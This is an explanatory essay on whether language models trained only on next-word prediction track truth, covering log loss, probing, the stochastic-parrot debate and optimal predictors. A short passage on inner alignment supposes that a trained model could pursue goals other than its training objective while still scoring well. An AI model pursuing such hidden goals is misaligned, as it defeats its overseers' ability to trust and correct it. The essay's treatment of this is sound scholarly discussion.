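# Whether Tracking Truth Helps a System Trained Only to Predict

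## What it means for a predictor to track truth

A predictor assigns probabilities to the next observation. Language models are predictors of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a good one gives "Paris" most of the probability. During training, its score for this prediction depends only on the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The model may use a stored fact about France, or it may rely on how often "Paris" appears near "France" and "capital" in English texts, and either method can produce the same score.

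Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that because a system is trained only to predict words, its internal workings cannot be sensitive to truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) calls this inference a mistake and treats the question as largely empirical.

A correct completion is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it learned her birthplace in training, or because her name sounds Swedish. To isolate such shortcuts, they invented people, so a model that still answered confidently across several phrasings could not have been recalling a fact. They also re-examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had treated as factual recall. The model had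 probably used a shortcut in 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it had probably never memorised them.

A network can also store a fact and fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small language model on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" about fictional countries. Both copies completed that sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", one copy gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other never did. The difference came from earlier training, which presented other facts to the successful copy in five phrasings and to the failing copy only as plain statements. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real facts. Excluding true-or-false checks, facts that models learned in multiple-choice form appeared in other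 tasks only 3% to 42% of the time.

### How training scores a predictor

The objective is the score that training improves. For a pure predictor, it depends only on the outputs. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast of 0.9 for the word that appears gives a loss of 0.15 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit, and 0.1 gives 3.3 bits. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a predictor that rules out something that then happens receives a very large loss.

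Over many forecasts, log loss is lowest when the probabilities match the actual frequencies. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. Suppose "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" 70% of the time, with words such as "a" or "home" following otherwise, and the score concerns only whether "Paris" comes next. A forecast of 0.7 then has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for an overconfident 0.9 and 1 bit for 0.5. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that paying people by such a rule gives them a reason to report their real degree of confidence. For a language model, though, the frequencies are those in text. If three texts in ten named Lyon as the capital of France, the best forecast would give "Lyon" a probability of 0.3.

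Training computes the score on data from a particular source, the training distribution. If most people with Swedish-sounding names in those texts were born in Sweden, a shortcut from such names to Sweden does little harm to the score. The shortcut can fail after a distribution shift, when the data a predictor is later given differs from the data it trained on. On texts about the Swedish-speaking minority in Finland, for example, it would often give the wrong birthplace, while a stored birthplace would still be correct.

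### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and further arithmetic transforms each vector separately. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "New Orleans is in", the vector for "in" can take up information from "New" and "Orleans". The network uses the final vector for "in" to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Louisiana" and very low for "aardvark". Training adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability on another pass.

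The internal states of a predictor are whatever it computes between input and output. In a transformer, these are the vectors in the intermediate layers. Researchers can read and overwrite any number in these vectors, but they need experiments to work out what a given pattern of numbers represents.

A network trained only to predict text is called a pre-trained model. It continues text plausibly, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. To make a chatbot, developers train it further on example prompts with suitable responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This further training rewards more than prediction, and the people ranking answers may well prefer true ones, so claims about what prediction alone can produce apply only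 to the pre-trained model.

Some internal states may correspond to latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a predictor can infer in order to predict observed ones. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a coin whose tosses can be observed but whose bias must be inferred. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. The best forecast for heads on the first toss is 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the biased coin to 0.85, and the forecast for heads rises to 0.84. The predictor is scored only on its forecasts of the tosses, and estimating the bias is an intermediate step. The numbers of heads and tails so far predict the next toss as well as the full sequence does, so the predictor needs only those counts. A summary of the past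 with that property is called a sufficient statistic. In text, latent variables might include the writer's native language, the topic, or whether a passage is satire.

### Process, facts and the truth of statements

A predictor tracks something if it has internal states that vary with that thing and it uses those states to produce its outputs. People who ask whether a language model tracks truth may have any of three targets in mind.

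A predictor could track the process that generates its data. For text, that process is people writing, with their habits, opinions and conventions. A world model consists of internal states that mirror the states and rules of such a process and that the predictor uses to predict. A predictor could also track the facts that the data are about, such as which city is the capital of France. Or it could track whether a given statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this last ability as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to compute its output. A network can hold facts without such a tag. It might produce "Paris" whenever a text calls for the name of France's capital, and still have no mechanism that classifies "The capital of France is Rome" as false.

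On a forum whose members think that a film studio staged the Moon landings, a post begins "The Moon landings took place in", and a predictor that has seen many such posts gives "a studio" a probability of 0.9. This excellent forecast rests on tracking the process that produces the posts, here the members' convictions and favourite phrases, without endorsing what they write. Networks that differ in what else they track could make the same forecast. One trained on the forum alone might have no internal state that represents the fact that astronauts reached the Moon in 1969. One trained on encyclopedias as well might have such a state but use it only when continuing encyclopedia articles, so that nothing in it marks the forum post as false. Another might have a state that marks the post as false and still predict "a studio".

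Researchers have built small versions of this conflict with capital cities. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), one test prompt states that the capital of France is Beijing and then begins the same sentence again. Someone predicting that text would expect "Beijing" to recur, whatever they knew about France. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used 62,992 prompts that paired countries with the wrong capitals, such as Poland with London. Its models gave either the real capital or the stated one at least 80% of the time. A model that answers "London" may still have learned that Poland's capital is Warsaw, because the prompt may simply have outweighed that fact.

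The truth of a statement is also easy to confuse with its other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that coincide with truth for most convenient test sentences, including being commonly believed, being accepted by scientists, and being believed by a particular person. In the forum case, a state that tracks whether members would agree with a sentence will match the truth about Houston's location but not about the Moon landings. Tests that used only sentences about Houston would therefore fail to distinguish the members' opinion from the truth.

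### When an internal state represents a property

We need a standard for deciding whether an internal state represents something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for neural networks. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

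Carrying information is the least demanding of these. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. For networks, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the internal states. Harding makes the measurement precise by scoring the probe with log loss. A probe's average loss cannot fall below the uncertainty about the property that remains once one knows the internal state. A yes-or-no property that holds half the time has an initial uncertainty of 1 bit. If a probe for that property averages a loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, the internal states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

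A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Harding also requires that the network use it. The test is to erase the information from the internal state, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. One of Harding's examples concerns the words "the man with the children". Suppose a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" as the next word. If erasing the information that the subject is singular leaves it at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the output moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model still favors a singular verb, so the intervention has disturbed something else.

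Whether a model uses a fact it has stored also depends on the task. Jang and colleagues took the model that never correctly answered "- Capital of X:" and replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the plain statement produces. Its accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The model had already stored the capitals but did not use them when given the list-style prompt.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between containing information and using it with an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong. A listener who reverses every tip will forecast well. Suppose the uncle is wrong nine times in ten, about rises and falls alike. On hearing "up", the listener should give a fall a probability of 0.9. The listener's average log loss will then be 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who has no information and says 0.5 each time. The tips therefore carry information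 about prices, but the listener's accurate forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own forecasts, not the reversed ones. A probe is like the listener. It is trained to improve its own accuracy, so it will turn any reliable pattern in the network into good forecasts, even a reliably wrong one, and its success doesn't show what the network does with the pattern.

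It is harder to define when an internal state is in error. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog with a neural state caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and can never be mistaken. Philosophers usually respond that the state's function is to detect flies, because evolution selected it for that, so a bee sets it off in error. In a neural network, training can give a state its function, as evolution does in the frog. Harding's test for error is to correct the internal state and see whether the output improves. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect this is because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the internal state from verb to noun makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, the suspicion was right. For the forum predictor, what counts as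 an error also depends on the state's function. A state that leads it to write "a studio" is correct about the members' opinions, and would be mistaken only if its function were to represent what happened on the Moon.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Not everyone accepts all of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include the possibility of error as a condition, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general.

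Tracking, as defined above, requires information and use, but belief requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a belief-like state be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to do well, that it be coherent across negations and rephrasings, that it work the same way across subjects, and that the model use it as one uses a belief. They treat each requirement as a matter of degree. A network that tracked the truth about cities with one pattern of activity and the truth about animals with an unrelated one would still track truth, but on their account it would have no single internal representation of what it believes.

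## The argument that truth can be a means to prediction

Critics deny that a system trained only to predict text can track truth. They base their argument on the task the system performs and don't measure what happens inside it. If they are right, there is no point in measuring it.

### The sceptical argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that a language model generates text without any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, they describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to statistics about how those forms combine, without reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot,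 "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part in its output.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by examining what users ask a model when they prompt it. In Shanahan's view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human-written text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. Likewise, "the Shire" is a good answer to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", and "little star" to "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same operation in all three cases, although "Neil Armstrong" is true of the real world, "the Shire" is true of a novel, and "little star" merely completes a rhyme.

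Shanahan also distinguishes predicting a word from knowing a fact. A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He calls it a category mistake to equate this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The nursery rhyme is meant to make the mistake obvious, since a system can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" although there is no corresponding fact. He concludes that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the sequences it predicts. The same sentence appears in the journal version, published in *Communications of the ACM* (Shanahan, 2024).

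Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A pre-trained language model only predicts which words are likely to follow other words.
2. Whether words are likely to come next is one question, and whether they are true is another.
3. If a system performs only one task, its internal mechanisms can be sensitive only to what that task is about.
4. Therefore, the mechanisms inside a pre-trained language model cannot be sensitive to truth.

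Neither paper states premise 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and that it may encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. He also considers that training might produce mechanisms worth calling knowledge or belief because they are the best way to predict. He answers that the model makes no judgements and cannot check its words against anything outside itself, whether the world or the agreement of other speakers. This argument is separate from the four steps above because it concerns what the model can check, whatever its task.

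Shanahan later clarified his position in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He rejected the view that a chatbot is *just* a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, and he regretted having written sentences that invited this reading. His claims were about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He finds it reasonable to speak of a bare model's encoded knowledge but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because the word is tied to behaviour and a bare model is passive. In one of his examples, a person can walk over to a pot, look at whether it is full of water, and change what they say, but a simple chatbot cannot. The word becomes more fitting as designers add images, web search and eventually a robot's body. The note does not return to the sentence about sensitivity to truth, and the clarified view doesn't depend on it. A bare model could be too passive to have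 beliefs in this sense and still have internal states that track truth.

### Ends and means

Levinstein and Herrmann deny that we can infer what a model's mechanisms can be sensitive to from what it outputs, which amounts to rejecting premise 3. Being able to tell truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting the next word, and if so, a system trained only to predict could acquire that ability. Their paper first circulated in 2023, and the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 presents this argument before their experiments with probes. In their companion paper, Herrmann and Levinstein say the sceptics mistakenly infer how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is.

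The main example is an investor who cares only about her returns. She probably relies on beliefs about how various firms will perform to decide what to buy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she has no beliefs just because she is maximising profit.

In the standard model of decision theory, an agent has a utility function U, which measures how much it wants each outcome, and a probability function P, which measures how strongly it believes that the world is in each possible state. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the investor has $100 and measures utility in dollars. Shares in a drug company will be worth $150 if regulators approve its new drug and $60 if they do not, while a savings account will pay back $104 either way. If she gives approval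 a probability of 0.6, the shares have an expected value of $114 and she buys them. If she gives it 0.3, their expected value is $87 and she chooses the savings account. Her utility function is the same in both cases and ranks only sums of money, but her choice depends on how likely she thinks regulators are to approve the drug.

Log loss is to a predictor what money is to an investor. Its formula doesn't mention capitals or physics, but the predictor's internal states may still track them. Shanahan's distinction still holds, because giving "Burundi" a high probability is different from tracking where Burundi is, just as buying shares is different from believing that regulators will approve a drug. But the probability may depend on tracking the location, as the purchase may depend on the belief.

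In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply the argument to a physics textbook. A system with some internal grasp of physics can predict the book's words more easily. Suppose the book asks how fast a stone is moving, in metres per second, after falling from rest for three seconds without air resistance. The book then gives the answer, 29.4. A predictor that expects a number but can't tell which might divide its probability equally among a hundred candidates, for a loss of 6.6 bits. One that multiplies 9.8 by 3 and gives the result a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Training that rewards lower loss therefore favours the predictor that does the multiplication, even though it is trained only to predict.

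The same authors object that the sceptical argument proves too much. Human thought also involves much pattern recognition and statistical learning, yet people do not usually deny on those grounds that humans understand things. Computer vision systems learn from patterns too, and many people accept that they represent features of the world. Intuition is also a poor guide to what a simple objective can produce. Shanahan (*Large Language Models*) recalls on his web page that a language model could continue a pattern after seeing a few examples, which he would not have expected from training on next-word prediction.

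### From useful to present

The investor is a counterexample to premise 3, which is therefore false as a general rule. This defeats the claim that a predictor cannot track truth, but it does not establish that any predictor does. The investor had beliefs before she began investing, whereas a network begins training with random weights, and whether it develops anything comparable is a further question. Even an investor can earn good returns without the relevant beliefs, by buying a small share of every company on the market while knowing nothing about any of them.

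Levinstein and Herrmann accept this, so they treat the question as largely empirical. They point to evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs, or beliefs of any kind, bring no advantage. Herrmann and Levinstein say they are entirely open to finding that language models have no belief-like representations.

Someone who wants to argue from the usefulness of a truth to its presence inside a predictor needs at least four more premises:

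- The truth affects the score.
- No cheaper substitute would serve as well.
- The network's architecture can compute it.
- Training finds it.

Many truths make no difference to the score. If nothing in a text depends on how many coins the writer had in a pocket, a predictor gains nothing by estimating the number. Other truths come up too rarely to affect the score much. If a question like the one about the falling stone appears once in a million words, a predictor that can do the multiplication saves about 6.5 bits on it, which averages 0.0000065 bits per word. Training may instead use the network's limited capacity for something more frequent, such as the spelling of common names. The score depends on the texts in the training distribution, so a fact can be important to people and still have little effect on it.

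A substitute for the truth can take up less of a network's capacity or be easier to learn. For example, a network can predict that people with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden, using a single rule for thousands of people whose birthplaces it would otherwise have to store separately. If a textbook reuses the same few exercises, a predictor can memorise the answers without learning the physics. Such substitutes can be less accurate than the truth and still be worth learning, if the savings in capacity or training outweigh the lost accuracy.

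The network must also be able to do the computation. Shanahan mentions that neural networks can approximate any computable function, and he allows that training might find truth-tracking mechanisms "given enough parameters, data, and computing power". But any real network has a fixed size, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each prediction. Checking whether a 300-digit number is prime may take more computation than the transformer can do in those layers, even if the next word of a text on number theory depends on the answer.

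Finally, training may never reach a good set of weights, even if one exists. Training changes the weights only in small steps. Once a network has learned a shortcut that works fairly well, there may be no small change that improves on it, even though a very different set of weights would score better. The argument from usefulness describes what an ideal search would pick, but training is a limited search.

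Levinstein and Herrmann write that a language model may be doing its best to track truths *in order to* predict accurately, but they add in a footnote that this ignores "nuances involving inner alignment". Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the same goal that its training rewarded. The two goals can differ because training only selects weights that score well, and a system with some other goal could also score well if pursuing that goal happened to produce good predictions during training. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people do not have that as their aim, and many use contraception.

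The footnote matters because the argument can be read in two ways. The literal reading treats the network as something like the investor, with accurate prediction as its goal and truth as its means. On a weaker reading, the network need not have goals. Training keeps a mechanism that tracks truth because it lowers the loss, much as evolution kept eyes because they helped animals survive. The weaker reading is enough to explain why a network would track truth, and it fits Herrmann and Levinstein, who note that by "goal" they strictly mean the training objective. They observe that humans, too, are partly products of a process that maximises the spread of genes, and still track the truth in some areas some of the time. If a network did have goals of its own, it might track the truths that served those goals, and the score would be a less reliable guide to which truths it tracked.

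Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. They inferred beliefs from a model's behaviour and tested how well those beliefs predicted its outputs. More capable models were generally more predictable in this way. This supports describing models' behaviour in terms of beliefs, but it does not show that training on prediction alone would have produced those beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reviewed work on internal states and found no consensus on whether such systems have beliefs.

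### Whether truth is the standard of correctness

Even a predictor that satisfied all four premises might not have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world. They point out that a belief is defective if it is false, while imagining has no such standard. It is a mistake to believe that one is head chef at a French restaurant when one is not, but not to imagine it. In a pre-trained model, they argue, an internal state does what it is supposed to do if it contributes to the right probabilities for the next word, even if the network builds a model of the world. A false but simpler model of the world may sometimes be the most efficient way to learn the training data, and its being false would then not be a flaw. They conclude that none of the network's internal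 states is a belief, because none has truth as its standard.

Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about consistency. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs shouldn't contain any, but language models learn from texts that contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's confidence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. If all the ways of agreeing have a total probability of 0.3 and all the ways of disagreeing have 0.1, the model's confidence is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%. If its training texts contradict one another enough, a pre-trained model could be more than 50% confident in both a claim and its negation. That would be irrational in a person, but the model may just be accurately reflecting what people write.

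Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained only on ordinary text. Truth could become a standard for a model's internal states if further training rewarded truthful answers, if a camera made those states responsive to what is in front of the camera, or if the training texts were chosen because they are true. Texts that merely happened to be true would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues admit that even human feedback may only connect the model to what the people giving it believe.

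Their argument is about belief and does not apply to tracking. They themselves say that a true model of the world would probably help in learning the data. A network that used such a model to predict would be tracking the facts.

Theories of selected function, on which the frog's neural state is for detecting flies, offer a way to resist the argument about belief as well. On these theories, the standard for a part can differ from the goal it serves. Evolution favoured hearts because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but a heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that pumps badly is defective even in an animal with many offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the right kind of selection process. Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, whereas mutations are random, but they do not think the difference matters, because both processes establish what counts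 as normal and abnormal performance. If training kept an internal state because it varied with which city was a country's capital, then the state's function is to track capitals. If the state indicates Sydney for Australia, it is in error, even on a web page whose author makes the same mistake and where the error improves the forecast.

How much this reply achieves depends on why training kept a given state. In a predictor trained only on the Moon-landing forum, states would have the function of tracking the members' opinions. If Hofweber and colleagues' false but simple model of the world survived because it was simple, its function would not include being true. Encyclopedias are a harder case because what they say about capitals is nearly always true, so training rewards tracking the text and tracking the truth almost equally. A theory of selected function then needs another principle to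 decide which of the two a state has the function of tracking.

A state that tracks facts and guides outputs might also be an acceptance rather than a belief. Friedman and Duede raise this possibility for language models, borrowing the term from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent but not assume so at home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too crude to distinguish the two, and that researchers would have to observe a model across many contexts, varying the evidence and the stakes.

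### Truths that do not affect the score

The comparison with the investor treats accurate belief as a tool, and the philosopher Thomas Kelly has criticised a related view of human reasoning. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, gives his definitions. A person shows epistemic rationality by believing what the evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable, and instrumental rationality by taking the means to their ends. The view Kelly criticises is that epistemic rationality is simply instrumental rationality in the service of goals such as finding out the truth about something.

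Kelly objects that people's reasons for belief do not depend on their goals in the way this view would lead us to expect. Someone who walks past a neighbour's house and sees a green front door has reason to believe that the door is green. The evidence gives them this reason even if they have no interest in the door and no plan that its colour could affect, and they would be irrational to conclude that the door was red.

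Kelly was writing about people, but his point suggests a limit to the argument about prediction. If truth matters to a predictor only as a means, the predictor has a "reason" to track only the truths that affect its score. It has no counterpart to the green door. A network might track capital cities closely, because texts mention them constantly, but track nothing about the plumbing of a small town that no text describes. Evidence in a prompt also wouldn't need to change the network's internal states if the change made no difference to any forecast. The investor is a misleading comparison here because, as a person, she has a general capacity to respond to evidence, which she also uses when no money is involved.

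None of this saves the sceptical argument, since sensitivity to some truths is still sensitivity to truth, but it does mean that usefulness supports selective tracking. How selective depends partly on the training data, and text written by millions of people covers an enormous range of subjects. It also depends on whether general methods take less capacity than special ones. A procedure for multiplication takes less capacity than a long list of answers, and a network that has learned it can get products right that appear in none of its training texts. In such cases, training the network to predict some truths also leads it to get others right. Isolated facts, such as a minor official's date of birth, don't follow from a general method, so the network must either store them one at a time or do without them.

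### What text can reveal about the world

The point about means and ends does not answer Shanahan's other argument, that a model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. Bender and Koller raised a similar worry in 2020 with a thought experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein retell. Two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or a tree, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate either person, including how they talk about trees. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The sceptic claims that the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is or predict how it works, because it knows only which words go with which, and that a language model is in the same position.

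Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, but they object to the assumption that it could learn nothing about the islands from the messages. A sufficiently capable reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists form hypotheses about microscopic processes from observed patterns. Suppose each islander's first message of the morning mentions rain on three days in ten, and the two send these messages before hearing from each other. If the remarks were unrelated, both would mention rain on about 9% of mornings. If the octopus finds that both do so on nearly 30%, it has good evidence that something beyond the cable affects both islands. The hypothesis also improves its forecasts. When one islander mentions rain, the octopus should raise its probability that the other does too from 0.3 to nearly 1.

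The octopus can learn only a limited amount this way. It can tell that the islands share some condition that comes and goes, and further messages might connect that condition with wet clothes, full barrels and cancelled fishing trips. But a different set of things with the same relations would produce the same messages. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone may not determine what an internal state refers to. A predictor's loss cannot determine it either, because two hypotheses that give every message the same probability have the same loss.

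Some philosophers think that causal history can fill this gap. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a theory tying representation to causes need not exclude language models. No cat ever acts on a model directly, but cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes the network's internal states. They add that a thing need not cause its own representation. A barometer indicates a coming storm although the storm does not cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. The octopus argument also applies only to systems that receive nothing but text, and many current models take in images too, using much the same architecture.

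Shanahan also holds that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless the system can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a language model can update in two ways. During training, its weights change in response to new text. After training, its internal states still change in response to the prompt, although this effect does not carry over to the next conversation. Both kinds of updating are responses to text, so they reflect the world only as far as the text does. If a town renames a street and nobody writes about it, a text-only model has no way to find out, whereas a resident can read the new sign. Whether this disqualifies the model's states as beliefs depends on how demanding the concept of belief is. Tracking the truth, however, depends on how closely the available text matches the facts. The match varies by subject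 and is very close for capital cities.

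## What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

Tracking a truth can help a system predict only if that truth affects its score. Under log loss, we can calculate exactly how much a given piece of information improves a predictor's score. We can also work out what a predictor must remember about the past to forecast as well as possible, and for some processes this includes a variable that nobody observes.

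### What a cue is worth

Suppose that an outcome *x* has the true probability p(*x*) and that a predictor gives it the probability q(*x*). The expected log loss is the sum, over all outcomes, of p(*x*) × log 1/q(*x*). This splits into two parts:

expected loss = sum of p(*x*) × log 1/p(*x*) + sum of p(*x*) × log p(*x*)/q(*x*)

The first part is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is and does not depend on the forecast. The second part is the divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities, which is zero if the forecast matches them exactly and positive otherwise. In the "Paris" example, the overconfident forecast's average loss of 1.10 bits consists of 0.88 bits of entropy and 0.22 bits of divergence.

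A cue changes the probabilities a predictor should assign. Suppose a station's log lists each day's train as "on time" or "late", and 80% of the entries are "on time". Each morning the stationmaster writes down a guess, which is right 70% of the time, on punctual and late days alike. By Bayes' rule, the train has a 0.90 chance of being on time when he guesses "on time", and a 0.63 chance when he guesses "late". "On time" is more likely in both cases, so a predictor that had to name a single outcome would always name "on time" and be right 80% of the time, with or without his guess.

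Under log loss, using the guess lowers the average loss. A predictor that ignores the guess forecasts 0.8 every day and has an average loss of 0.722 bits. One that uses it forecasts 0.90 on 62% of days, with an average loss of 0.459 bits, and 0.63 on the other 38%, with an average loss of 0.949 bits. Its overall average is 0.645 bits, a reduction of about 0.08 bits a day. This reduction equals the average divergence of the constant forecast of 0.8 from the two better-informed probabilities, which is the mutual information between the guess and the outcome. In general, ignoring a cue raises the average loss by exactly the information the cue carries about the outcome.

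*On Experiments* (2025) derives the same equality for observations in general. It also shows that a processed copy of an observation never carries more information about the outcome than the original. If a clerk copies the stationmaster's guesses and makes some mistakes, the copies are worth at most as much as the guesses.

The equality is closely tied to log loss. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked which loss functions give cues a sensible value. They required that merging outcomes a cue doesn't help distinguish should never make the cue more valuable. For example, if the log listed late trains in pencil or in ink, and the stationmaster's guess gave no hint as to which, treating both as "late" should not raise the value of his guess. With three or more possible outcomes, only mutual information meets this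 requirement, apart from the choice of units. With two, other measures also meet it, including the increase in the share of correct single guesses, which is zero for the stationmaster's guess.

The value of a cue also depends on what else the predictor has. If the stationmaster bases his guesses entirely on a weather report that appears in the same log, a predictor that makes full use of the report gains nothing from the guesses. Similarly, the value of a fact about the world depends on what it adds to the information already in the text. A fact that the predictor infers adds no information, because the predictor's internal states are computed from its input. Tracking a hidden variable can therefore help only by keeping useful information from past input or putting it in a form that is easier to use.

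### Summaries that lose nothing

Much of the past is usually irrelevant to predicting the future. For the coin that may be biased, the numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, so a predictor can forget the order of the tosses.

*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* recounts how Crutchfield and Young found a general way to construct the smallest summary of this kind. They grouped the possible pasts of a process into causal states, with two pasts in the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The study of these states is called computational mechanics.

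The main theorems are in Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), *Computational Mechanics*. They imagine a predictor that sorts all possible pasts into groups and remembers only which group the actual past belongs to. They measure the memory this takes by the entropy of the group, which is the average number of bits needed to record it. They then prove that:

- No grouping predicts better than the causal states, which predict as well as the complete past.
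- Any other grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory.
- A grouping that predicts equally well with equally little memory is the same as the causal states, except perhaps for pasts that have probability zero.

If a group mixes pasts from two causal states, the predictor can't distinguish them and must make the same forecast for both. But those pasts give different probabilities for some future, so the forecast is wrong for at least one of them, and its divergence from the true probabilities adds to the loss. An optimal grouping therefore never mixes causal states. It may divide one causal state into several groups, but the group still determines the causal state.

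The memory of any optimal predictor of this kind therefore varies with the causal state, whatever else it stores. The predictor also uses that information, since it has nothing else to base its forecasts on. So it tracks the causal state in the sense defined at the start.

The theorems apply to sequences of separate symbols whose statistics don't change over time. They also assume that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and gets information only from the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a very weak sense, to mean that one kind of event is regularly followed by another. A causal state belongs to the process that generates the data. For text, it would be everything about the words so far that bears on what people will write next, which may or may not include the facts they are writing about.

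### The even process

Researchers in computational mechanics often use a small example called the even process. A hidden machine has two states, A and B. In state A, it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. An observer sees only the symbols. Because the machine emits one 1 when it moves to B and another when it returns to A, the 1s between two 0s come in blocks of even length, as in 0110111100.

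In the long run, the machine spends two thirds of its time in A, and two thirds of its symbols are 1s. A predictor with no memory does best by giving 1 a probability of 2/3 every time, for an average loss of 0.918 bits per symbol. Remembering the last symbol lowers the average to 0.874 bits. After a 0, which is a third of the time, the machine must be in A, so the best forecast for 1 is 1/2, with a loss of 1 bit. After a 1, the machine is equally likely to be in A or B, so the best forecast for 1 is 3/4, with an average loss of 0.811 bits. A predictor that tracks the hidden state loses 1 bit whenever the machine is in A and nothing when it is in B, for an average of 0.667 bits. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) gives the same figure, two thirds of a bit, as the entropy of the process per symbol, so no predictor can do better.

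| What the predictor remembers | Average loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.874 |
| The last 2 symbols | 0.792 |
| The last 4 symbols | 0.730 |
| The last 10 symbols | 0.675 |
| The hidden state | 0.667 |

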